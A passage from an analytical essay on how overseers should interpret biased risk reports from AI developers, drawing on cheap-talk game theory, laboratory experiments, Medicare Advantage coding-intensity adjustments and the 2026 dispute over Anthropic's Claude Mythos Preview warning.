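This lean doesn't allow a finer division. The same indifference condition makes each range wider than its more dangerous neighbor by four times the size of the lean, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than the whole scale. Three ranges are possible only if the size of the lean is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. With a lean of −0.05, for example, the boundaries between three ranges fall at about 0.53 and 0.87.

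With two ranges, the boundary between them is at ½ plus twice the lean, so it reaches the top of the scale when the lean is ¼. At that point, the developer with the most dangerous possible model, at 1, wants the overseer to act on 0.75. The overseer acts on 1 if the developer confesses, and on 0.5, the average of the whole scale, if the developer says nothing useful. Both are equally far from 0.75, so not even this developer gains by confessing, and with any larger lean it would strictly prefer to hide. Reports then convey nothing, and the overseer should ignore them.

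For risk reports, this means the overseer learns more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance. In the example with a lean of −0.1, "higher risk" narrows the true risk to a range 0.3 wide, while "lower risk" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. Even if a company gave an exact figure with its reassurance, such as 0.12, the overseer would learn no more than from the words "lower risk".

The categories also work only if both sides expect them. If the overseer ignores every report, the developer has no reason to write informative ones, so there is always also an equilibrium in which reports convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, both sides would choose the finest available categories if they could agree before the developer learned its risk. The overseer's estimates are correct on average in all these equilibria, so the developer's lean never lowers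 the average estimate and only makes the overseer less well informed.

### Lying costs on a scale with an end

AI developers do face some consequences for a false report, so the truth is somewhere between the case where lying has no consequences and the b/c result. That result also assumes that a developer can always report a risk a few points lower than the true one. But a real risk scale usually ends at "negligible", so a developer with a true risk of 3 can't understate it by 4.

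Kartik proves that when the reporting scale is bounded and the overseer knows the developers' bias, reports never reveal every developer's risk, however strongly developers are deterred from lying. Each developer has to understate its risk to avoid looking riskier than it is, and those with safer models run out of room at the low end of the scale. In the equilibria that Kartik considers most plausible, developers with riskier models report distinct figures that the overseer can decode, while those with safer models cluster at the low end.

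Kartik's formulas are for a sender that wants to look higher on a scale, but they can be reversed for a developer that wants its risk to look lower. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, a lean of −10 and a lying cost of 1, the reversed formulas give the following reports.

| True risk | Report | Acted-on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 96.3 | 90 | 96.3 |
| 79.5 | 70 | 79.5 |
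| 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 13.8 | 0 | 6.9 |

The developer with the riskiest model reports truthfully, because the overseer couldn't think any worse of it. As risk falls from there, the understatement grows quickly and then levels off at 10 points, which is b/c. A developer whose true risk is 13.8 is indifferent between reporting 3.8, which the overseer decodes correctly, and reporting zero. Nobody reports a figure between 0 and 3.8. A developer whose model has no risk truthfully reports zero, but the overseer treats its risk as 6.9 because developers with risks up to 13.8 also report zero.

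More developers report zero when lying is easier. With c = ¼ and the same lean, every developer with a true risk below about 38 does so, and the overseer treats each one's risk as 19. When c falls below roughly 0.22 in this example, the developers reporting zero can split into groups that attach different explanations. Kartik gives the example of a firm whose earnings figures are hard to falsify but which can freely add any commentary. Risk reports similarly combine test results that take effort to distort with a discussion that doesn't.

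A lean of 30 points on this scale is too large for cheap talk to convey any information, but Kartik's results imply that even a modest lying cost (c above 0.05) allows reports to convey some.

The same calculations bear on whether an overseer should use reports or let the developer decide. As Kartik recounts, Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that when the informed party can say anything without penalty (cheap talk), leaving the decision to that party beats listening to it unless the two sides' interests are far apart. In the uniform example, listening never beats delegating whenever cheap talk can convey any information. For a lean of −10, the overseer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) compares as follows.

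| Arrangement | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Overseer decides without a report | 29 |
| Overseer decides after cheap talk | 18 |
| Developer decides | 10 |
| Overseer decides, lying cost of ¼ | 7 |
| Overseer decides, lying cost of 1 | 1.5 |

When a developer makes the release decision itself, the decision is off by exactly the size of the developer's bias. The alternative is for officials to decide after hearing the developer's report. In Kartik's numerical results, a lying cost of ¼ is enough to make this better than leaving the decision to the developer, whatever the size of the bias. Developers already make most release decisions, and these figures suggest that moving the decision to officials would help only if the lying cost were high enough. This assumes that officials are as good as the developer at turning a risk estimate into a decision, and that they know the size of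 the developer's bias.

### Scales without an end, and readers who don't adjust

The crowding at zero disappears if the scale has no end in the direction the developer favors. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove that full revelation is then possible for any lying cost above zero, through reports that all sound better than the truth. In their worked example, the distortion is zero at the scale's one endpoint and approaches b/c further along. A reader who understands the pattern can recover the truth exactly.

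Risk can be put on such a scale. A company could report the chance of a catastrophe as one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion, and it could always choose a smaller number. A rating whose best grade is "low" forces many different models into that grade, whereas orders of magnitude leave room to tell them apart. But the proof requires that a bigger lie always carry a larger marginal penalty. If nobody can test either claim, a company may face no greater penalty for writing "one in a billion" than for writing "one in a million". Lying would then carry almost no penalty, and the extra room on the scale would be of little use.

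Kartik and colleagues also consider readers who don't work backward from the equilibrium. Some take a report literally, while others use a cautious rule of thumb that adjusts for some bias without working out the actual amount. If developers with b = −4 and c = 1 all report 4 points low, a reader who believes them is off by 4, and one who habitually adds 2 is off by 2. Such readers are probably common among the investors and customers who see a developer's published summaries.

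Such readers also change what the developer writes, even if it faces no penalty for lying. Suppose a developer cares about the average belief of its whole audience, and a quarter of that audience is naive, meaning that it takes reports at face value. With a lean of −4, the developer understates its risk by 16 points, which is the lean divided by the naive share. The naive quarter's estimate is then 16 points too low and everyone else learns the true risk, so the average belief is 4 points too low, as the developer wanted. If only a tenth of the audience is naive, the developer understates its risk by 40 points to reach the same average.

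A developer facing a single overseer who might be naive uses the same formula but does worse. Understating the risk further helps the developer if the overseer is sophisticated but hurts it if the overseer is naive, because a naive overseer would then act on a figure even lower than the developer wants. The risk of being taken literally therefore works like a penalty for lying. It restrains only a developer that has a particular target figure, since one that always prefers a lower figure loses nothing when a naive overseer believes its report.

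*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) again assumes a scale with an endpoint. The result resembles Kartik's, in that the reader can infer the true risk from reports over part of the range, while reports bunch at the favorable end. On a 100-point risk scale with a lean of −10 and an even chance that the reader is naive, the paper's formulas imply that developers whose true risk is above 24 understate it by 20 points and the rest report zero. If the chance of naivety falls to 30%, developers above 35 understate by 33 points and those below report zero.

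Warning readers about bias can therefore make reports less informative. In this equilibrium, both naive and sophisticated readers do worse, on average, as the share of sophisticated readers grows. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one equilibrium of a model with a small bias. The model also has equilibria in which reports convey only Crawford and Sobel's categories, but Ottaviani and Squintani consider those less plausible because they require readers to draw odd conclusions from unexpected reports.

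Ottaviani and Squintani suggest that reducing the bias may work better than educating the audience. Kartik and colleagues don't compare the two, but they explain why a conflict of interest might need regulating. If every reader were sophisticated, a bank would choose to separate its stock analysts from its investment bankers, because the conflict would only reduce its credibility. When some readers are naive, the bank can profit from the conflict, so the law may have to require the separation. They argue that this protects naive readers without harming those who could decode the reports anyway. The equivalent for an AI company would be to keep the people who assess a model's risk independent of those who profit from its release.

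### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the lean, remove the penalty for lying and observe the truth, so they can check these predictions directly. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran the best-known test, mostly with undergraduates at UCLA. A computer showed one player, the sender, a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most by matching the true number, and the sender earned the most if the action exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, the lean, which both players knew. No two players were paired more than once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

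The table compares the correlations that Cai and Wang observed with those in the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between number and message means full honesty, and a correlation of 1 between message and action means full trust.

| Sender's lean | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, actual | Message and action, predicted | Message and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
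| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Honesty and trust both fell as interests diverged, as Sobel and Crawford's theory predicts. But except where the theory already predicted complete honesty, senders gave away more than they should have and receivers relied on it more than they should have. With a lean of 4, messages ought to have been worthless and receivers ought to have chosen 5 every time. This is what happened instead, over 580 rounds:

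| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Senders chose the most favorable message, 9, in 57% of rounds. Ottaviani and Squintani point out that this crowding at the end of the scale, together with the greater accuracy of low messages, fits their model of partly naive audiences. Receivers discounted high messages too little. When they saw a 9, they subtracted 2.4 on average, but the correct discount was 3.0.

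Receivers trusted the messages too much and earned less than they would have expected from ignoring them. They averaged 65.8 points per round, compared with an expected 71.6 from always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, above the predicted 29.5. The messages contained useful information, so receivers could have beaten 71.6 by discounting them correctly.

Cai and Wang explain the results by sorting players into types according to how many steps ahead they think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. One step up, a sender who expects to be believed adds the lean to the true number, and a receiver who expects that subtracts it. About three quarters of the players fitted one of the types in this scheme. When the lean was 4, senders who had seen a 1 sent 35 of the 80 messages of 5, as they would if they were adding the lean.

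These are the first steps in the row for c = 0, where the understatement went from 4 to 8 to 12. Most players seem to have stopped early. An official might also use a fixed discount like subtracting the lean, but it would have done poorly here. It turns a message of 5 into a 1, when the true number averaged 3.3, and a 9 into a 5, when the average was 6.0.

Receivers didn't improve with practice. Cai and Wang had 32 people play 31 rounds with a lean of 4, showing them the true number after each round. Receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Overseers of AI companies, who seldom learn the true risk, have even less chance of learning the right adjustment from experience. Excessive deference to experts probably wasn't the cause either, because the results barely changed in a session where senders had only imperfect information.

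Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants were also more honest than the theory predicts, although their behavior came closer to the theory when the game had three possible numbers instead of five. Some of the extra honesty may therefore come from the difficulty of thinking the game through, which should matter less for a company with lawyers and months to prepare.

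Asking senders for a number might also encourage crude exaggeration, since a number is an awkward way to say "somewhere in the upper half". Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 participants in Pittsburgh. Senders knew a number between −100 and 100 and wanted the receiver to choose an action either 40 or 80 above it. Some senders picked their message on a numeric slider, and others typed free text. Free text made receivers' actions track the true number more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.47 for numeric messages. Most of the extra earnings went to the senders, and the receivers' gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

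Minozzi and Woon also sum up 25 years of such experiments. People reliably convey less as their interests diverge, but there is little or no evidence that they sort the truth into the ranges that Sobel and Crawford describe. Senders mostly add to the true number, and receivers can still infer more than the theory allows. The experiments can't show whether senders do this because they dislike lying or because they don't think many steps ahead. The difference matters to an overseer because an organization can hire people to think further ahead, and its staff may find it easier to shade a document that dozens of colleagues have edited than to lie to one person.

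### What a fixed adjustment loses

An official who happens to add b/c points by habit does as well as one who has worked out the equilibrium, at least away from the ends of the scale. The habit fails when the developer's circumstances change. From the best-reply formula, the overseer's error under any fixed discount is:

a − θ = (b − cd)/(1 + c)

It is zero only if d = b/c. Suppose an overseer has correctly settled on adding 4 points for a developer with b = −4 and c = 1, and then stops monitoring.

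| What changes | Report minus true risk | Acted-on risk minus true risk | Points the overseer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lean doubles to −8 | −6 | −2 | 8 |
| Lying cost rises to 4 | −1.6 | +2.4 | 1 |
| Lying cost falls to ¼ | −6.4 | −2.4 | 16 |

A developer's lean can change in a few days, as other developers' leans probably did when the government's order forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The cost of lying also changes with the law. If the New York and Illinois statutes that take effect in January 2027 make false reports more expensive, an overseer who keeps using an adjustment that suited the 2026 reports will start to overestimate the risk of the same companies' models.

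The equilibrium discount is harder to get right than it looks from the formula. When the cost of lying, c, is low, a small error in estimating it has a large effect. With a lean of −4, the correct mark-up is 16 points if c is 0.25 and 20 points if c is 0.2, and no regulator could measure that difference in c. An overseer also can't work out the correct mark-up from the reports themselves. If reported risk falls by 4 points across the industry, companies may have built safer models, in which case the overseer should leave its adjustment unchanged, or they may have begun to understate risk by 4 more points, in which case it should add another 4.

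## One adjustment applied to honest and strategic reporters alike

The formula b/c assumes that every developer shades its reports. Some probably don't, because of conscience, fear of a leak or the habits of their safety staff. An overseer who can't tell which developers shade their reports has to choose one adjustment for all of them.

### The mark-up that is right on average

Suppose a share h of developers always reports truthfully. The rest are strategic, meaning that they make the best reply to the adjustment they expect, so they misreport by (b + d)/(1 + c). The overseer's adjustment is right on average when it equals the average misreport across both groups:

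d = (1 − h)(b + d)/(1 + c)

Solving for d gives:

d = (1 − h)b/(c + h)

With no honest developers, the formula for d reduces to b/c. With b = −4, c = 1 and h = ½, it gives d = −1.33, so the overseer adds 1.33 points to every report. Strategic developers report 2.67 points too low, so the overseer still treats their models as 1.33 points safer than they are, and honest developers' models as 1.33 points riskier.

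The overseer can't do better by thinking harder. If all levels of risk are equally common, a report of 30 is as likely to come from an honest developer at 30 as from a strategic one at 32.67, and the average of those is 31.33. But an adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for every developer. If the overseer approves models with a risk of up to 50, it refuses an honest developer at 49, whose adjusted report is 50.33, and approves a strategic one at 51, whose adjusted report is 49.67.

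The table shows how the result depends on the share of honest developers, again with b = −4 and c = 1.

| Honest share | Points the overseer adds | Strategic developers understate by | Error for honest developers | Error for strategic developers | Gain from abandoning honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.3 | +0.6 | −1.7 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | +1.3 | −1.3 | 7.1 |
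| 25% | 2.4 | 3.2 | +2.4 | −0.8 | 10.2 |
| Almost none | 4 | 4 | +4 | 0 | 16 |

The last column applies to an honest developer with the same bias as the others. Its loss from an honest report is ½(b + d)². Switching to the strategic report would reduce that loss by a fraction 1/(1 + c), after counting the ordinary penalty for lying. The developer stays honest only if some further objection to lying outweighs this reduction.

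That saving grows as the share of honest developers falls, so a small drop in that share can lead the rest to start shading too. Suppose 55% of developers are honest, and the least scrupulous of them would start shading for a gain of 7. The gain is 6.7, so nobody switches. Then a few strategic companies enter the market and the honest share falls to 50%. The gain rises to 7.1, and half of the honest developers start shading. With only 25% still honest, the overseer has to add 2.4 points and the gain reaches 10.2. If the remaining honest developers would shade for any gain above 10, they switch too, and the mark-up ends at 4.

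An overseer can also cause this by being too suspicious. If it assumes from the start that everyone shades, and so adds 4 points to each report, the gain from switching immediately rises to 16 and these honest developers start shading too. Developers with no lean are less easily tempted. With a mark-up of 1.33, such a developer would gain only 0.4 by shading its report to offset it.

### How Medicare pays private insurers

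The closest real case is in American health insurance. Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that 55% of eligible members chose private plans in 2025 and projects that the government will pay those plans $615 billion in 2026.

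A plan receives a fixed amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score. The average score in traditional Medicare is 1, and a sicker member scores higher. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, calculates the score from the member's age, sex and similar facts, and from diagnoses that the plan submits. CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using costs in traditional Medicare. Doctors there mostly bill for procedures and have little reason to record every condition, whereas a plan earns more for each diagnosis it adds.

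*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, whose plan receives about $10,900 a year. If the plan reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, it receives about $12,900.

The extra diagnosis may well be correct. "Coding intensity" means how thoroughly someone's conditions are recorded, and KFF notes that a high level isn't necessarily fraudulent. But the government still overpays for an accurate extra diagnosis if traditional Medicare would not have recorded it, because the price list is based on traditional Medicare's less complete records. An "honest" plan here is one that codes as traditional Medicare does, which is a looser meaning of "honest" than the model's.

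Congress responded with a uniform discount. CMS cut all plans' scores by 3.41% in each year from 2010 to 2013. The law then set a minimum cut of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to 5.9% by 2018 and has stayed there. CMS has never cut scores by more than the minimum, though the law allows it to.

The cut is a percentage, so it works like a weight (w) of 0.941 on each report. It lowers the plan's payment for the man in KFF's example by about $690 if the plan doesn't add the obesity diagnosis. It reduces the reward for adding that diagnosis by only about $120, from about $2,090 to $1,970.

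### What the cut left behind

To measure coding intensity, MedPAC compares plan members with people in traditional Medicare who have the same mix of age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution. It assumes that these groups are equally sick on average, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, describe the measure as a ratio of ratios:

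(plans' average score ÷ traditional Medicare's average score) ÷ (plans' score from demographics alone ÷ traditional Medicare's score from demographics alone)

For example, if plans' scores are 5% higher than traditional Medicare's but demographics predict they would be 5% lower, coding intensity is 1.05/0.95 − 1, or about 10.5%.

The table gives MedPAC's estimates, which are projections for 2025 and 2026.

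| Year | Coding intensity before the cut | Left after the cut | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% | 4% | $7 billion |
| 2016 | 8% | 2% | $4 billion |
| 2017 | 8% | 2% | $4 billion |
| 2018 | 10% | 3% | $7 billion |
| 2019 | 11% | 4% | $10 billion |
| 2020 | 12% | 5% | $13 billion |
| 2021 | 13% | 7% | $21 billion |
| 2022 | 17% | 10% | $33 billion |
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
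| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

The cut came closest to matching the distortion in 2016 and 2017, partly because CMS had just dropped some diagnoses that plans recorded unusually often. Coding intensity rose by seven percentage points between 2018 and 2023, while the cut stayed at 5.9%. About half of the coding intensity in 2023 came from chart reviews and health risk assessments, which plans use far more than traditional Medicare does. In a chart review, staff search medical records for conditions that doctors didn't report. In a health risk assessment, members answer questions about their health, sometimes at home. In 2022, plans recorded 9 million conditions that appeared only in a chart review and 5.7 million that appeared only in an assessment.

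In *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, Correa and Patil attribute the growth after 2018 to plans adapting to the cut. The timing fits, but the evidence doesn't rule out other explanations. CMS applied the cut to every plan at once, so there are no exempt plans for comparison. Plans were also acquiring better software and buying doctors' practices. In addition, plans gain from every increase in a score, with no target at which they stop. In the basic model, a developer with that kind of payoff doesn't exaggerate more when it faces a discount, and a lower weight makes it exaggerate slightly less. The $1,970 reward is enough to explain the growth without any reaction to the cut.

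### Who loses from a uniform cut

Insurers' coding varies widely around the average. MedPAC found that the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's coding level to about 20% above it in 2024. After a 5.9% cut, the lowest-coding insurer's scores are about 13% below what its members would have scored under traditional Medicare's coding, and the highest-coding insurer's are about 13% above. About half of all insurers, covering 16% of members, coded below the level that the cut allows for and so lost money from it, while the other half kept a surplus.

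The insurers that gain are mostly large. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) compared 193 insurers and, according to AJMC (2025), attributed $33 billion in extra 2021 payments to coding differences, with 42% going to UnitedHealth Group. But Kaiser Permanente, also one of the largest, had risk scores below the industry average.

Estimates for individual insurers are less certain than the national average, because an insurer that seems to code lightly may have healthier members. But the estimates vary so widely that one percentage is unlikely to suit every insurer. MedPAC calculates that removing the whole average difference in 2026 would require a 9.3% cut. That cut would penalize the low coders further and still leave the highest coders with a surplus.

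MedPAC also shows how the surplus affects competition, using three hypothetical plans with identical members who each cost $900 a month. Medicare gives plans part of the difference between their bid and a benchmark that rises with the risk score, and the plans spend this rebate on extra benefits.

| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Monthly rebate per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 |
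| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 |

Plan B codes more diagnoses and can offer more benefits than plan Z, which provides better care. If members choose plans for their benefits, plan B will gain members from the others. The share of members in honest plans can therefore fall even if no plan changes how it codes. Some plans probably do change their coding. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, said that the payment system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game" because plans must code aggressively to stay competitive.

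This resembles the unraveling in the model, but the main cause is different, because plans would have a reason to code more even without the cut. The cut adds to the pressure by taking revenue from plans that haven't coded heavily, and nobody has measured how many of them began coding heavily as a result.

### Changing which diagnoses count

In 2024 CMS began to phase in a new formula for risk scores, known as V28, which took full effect in 2026. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) reports that V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes. These included codes for malnutrition and for angina, a type of chest pain, which plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Plans had also been reporting diabetes with complications unusually often and diabetes without them unusually rarely. V28 gives both the same value,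 so plans no longer gain from the more serious label.

V28 in effect gives zero weight to the parts of a report that are easiest to inflate, so it takes the most from the plans that relied on those parts. In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, Johnson scored the same 2024 members under both formulas and found that coding intensity was 18% under the old one and 9% under V28. The table groups insurers by how heavily they coded under the old formula.

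| Coding intensity under the old formula | Share of members | Change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

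The lightest coders lost almost nothing and the heaviest lost the most, which a flat cut can't achieve. Marr and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 data. Scores were 5.8% lower under V28 on average, but 18% lower at the insurer SCAN and essentially unchanged at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan.

The targeting is still rough. Three insurers with coding intensity between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old formula ended up at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28. Johnson also found that, for the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap with traditional Medicare, the codes V28 kept still accounted for 70% of the difference in coding rates.

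Plans can also adapt their coding to the new formula. Correa and Patil report that companies already sell training and AI tools for coding under V28. In 2024, the first year, V28 reduced coding intensity by about two percentage points more than MedPAC had projected, so there was little sign of a quick recovery. But 2024 is the only year with full data, and V28 then determined only a third of each payment, so plans had less to gain from adapting than they do now.

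For 2027, CMS will also stop counting most diagnoses from chart reviews not linked to a medical visit. It expects this to lower payments by about 1.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, warns that insurers may simply link the reviews to visits or get doctors to report the same conditions, which would add paperwork and save little. A larger flat cut is crude, but it has the advantage that plans can't escape it by relabeling a diagnosis. It would also lower payments to honest plans.

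Another option is to vary the cut by insurer. CMS kept a uniform 5.9% cut, but its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) reports that several commenters on the 2027 proposals suggested tiers, with larger cuts for heavier coders. If the tiers depended on past coding, an insurer that added diagnoses this year would face a larger cut later, so exaggeration would become more costly. Bank regulators do something similar when they raise a bank's capital multiplier after its risk model has performed badly. The drawback is that an insurer whose members really are sicker could end up in the wrong tier.

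### The dispute over the size of the problem

Insurers argue that MedPAC has exaggerated the problem all along. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), by the insurers' trade association AHIP, points out that CMS studies coding differences every year and has concluded that the minimum cut is sufficient. CMS repeated that conclusion for 2027, but its response to critics gave no supporting figures.

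CMS officials, including Medicare director Chris Klomp, did publish figures in a January 2026 paper. They applied V28 to 2022 data and found that only 1.5% to 2% of excess coding would have remained after the 5.9% cut. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) contrasts this with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10% and concludes that MedPAC's method has major flaws.

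The two figures are for different formulas. MedPAC's 10% is for the old formula, which set payments in 2022, while the officials calculated what V28 would have done that year if plans had coded in the same way. KFF considers the officials' result consistent with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow over time. If it grew by 0.7 percentage points a year, as MedPAC assumes, 1.5% to 2% in 2022 would become 4.3% to 4.8% by 2026, which is close to MedPAC's figure.

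Other objections to MedPAC are stronger. Its method would overstate coding intensity if plan members were sicker than people of the same age, sex and circumstances in traditional Medicare. MedPAC cites a study in which Oseran and colleagues checked this with laboratory data. They found no more obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or chronic kidney disease among plan members, which supports MedPAC's assumption, but they found more diabetes. MedPAC's projections have also been unreliable. In March 2025 it estimated that year's coding intensity at 16.4%, then lowered the figure to 12.5% a year later.

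Studies that use other methods mostly support MedPAC on coding. Jacobs and Layton, who followed people as they moved from traditional Medicare into private plans, estimated coding intensity at 18.6% in 2021, well above MedPAC's 13%. There is more disagreement about the total overpayment, which also depends on whether plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict. MedPAC puts the total at 14% for 2026, whereas the Congressional Budget Office projects 5% to 10%, according to CRFB's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). The dispute continued in September 2026, when MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its analysis at an insurers' event (Pifer Parduhn, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, 2026).

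Insurers also warn that further cuts would hurt members, though so far insurers have absorbed most of the loss from V28. KFF cites an analysis of V28's first two years, which found that reduced benefits and higher costs for members amounted to 17% to 24% of the expected fall in payments.

### From insurers to AI developers

Medicare plans gain by reporting more risk, while an AI developer usually gains by reporting less. The algebra is easy to adapt by reversing the signs, but understated risk is harder to check in practice. A plan that exaggerates has to submit a specific diagnosis, which someone can compare with a medical record, whereas a developer that understates risk may only have to report that its tests found nothing alarming.

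Medicare also has a benchmark that AI regulators lack. Millions of people in traditional Medicare have doctors with little reason to add diagnoses, so analysts can estimate how far plans' reports depart from ordinary ones. Even so, the experts disagree by several percentage points, and the legal minimum has stayed the same for nine years. An official who adds 10 points to every AI company's risk report can't check whether 10 is too many in this way, because there is no comparable group of disinterested developers.

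On the other hand, a regulator of frontier AI deals with only a few companies, compared with more than 160 for Medicare, so it can study each developer separately and has less need for a uniform adjustment. It could also borrow the idea behind V28 by giving no credit for reassuring results that depend heavily on the developer's own choices, such as how hard its testers tried to make a model do something dangerous. A developer that already tests thoroughly would lose little under this rule, whereas a flat mark-up would penalize it as much as any other developer.

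## When the overseer does not know which way the developer leans

Medicare officials know insurers want their members to look sicker, because every plan then earns more. An AI developer may want to look safe to avoid restrictions, or dangerous to impress customers and shape policy, and the overseer often can't tell which motive is stronger. Raising every reported risk estimate corrects for a company that hides danger, but makes the error worse if the company has exaggerated it.

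### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 this uncertainty became a public argument. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access so they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names partners such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, mentions over 40 other organizations, and reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for the program and published a price for participants of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

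A warning like this also works as an advertisement. Alex Stamos of the startup Corridor accepted that AI hackers were a real threat but called Anthropic's presentation a "marketing schtick", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*. Other critics accused the company of "regulatory capture", which usually means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) treats the two charges as one, but the warning can work as marketing if customers believe it, while regulatory capture requires officials to believe it.

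David Sacks had made the second charge six months earlier, while serving as the White House AI czar. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). On Mythos, Sacks told reporters that the world had "no choice" but to take the cyber threat seriously, but that it was hard to ignore Anthropic's "history of scare tactics".

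Some who backed the warning had interests of their own. The Star quotes an executive at Palo Alto Networks who expected a catastrophic attack involving AI agents within the year, and one at CrowdStrike who feared a massive influx of new vulnerabilities. Both companies were Glasswing partners, and both sell protection against such attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had no product to sell, and it had run similar tests on AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of hacking exercises at expert level, a level no model had passed before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16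 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10.

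These results support Anthropic's account of what the model could do. They don't show whether it was too dangerous to release, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that judging Anthropic's motives was not the institute's task. A company can have a commercial reason to issue a warning that is true. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* accepts that there may be some truth in the publicity theory, but calls it naive and dangerous to dismiss the warning.

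Two months later, people had reason to suspect the opposite. Anthropic had said in April that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this disruptive, but in June it released a public version, Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. People who thought the April warning exaggerated could take the release as confirmation, while those who had believed it could suspect Anthropic of now playing down the danger to sell the model. Sacks, who had complained of scare tactics in April, accused Anthropic after the release of refusing to fix a dangerous flaw in Fable 5. Anthropic could also have been honest both times, given Fable 5's filters.

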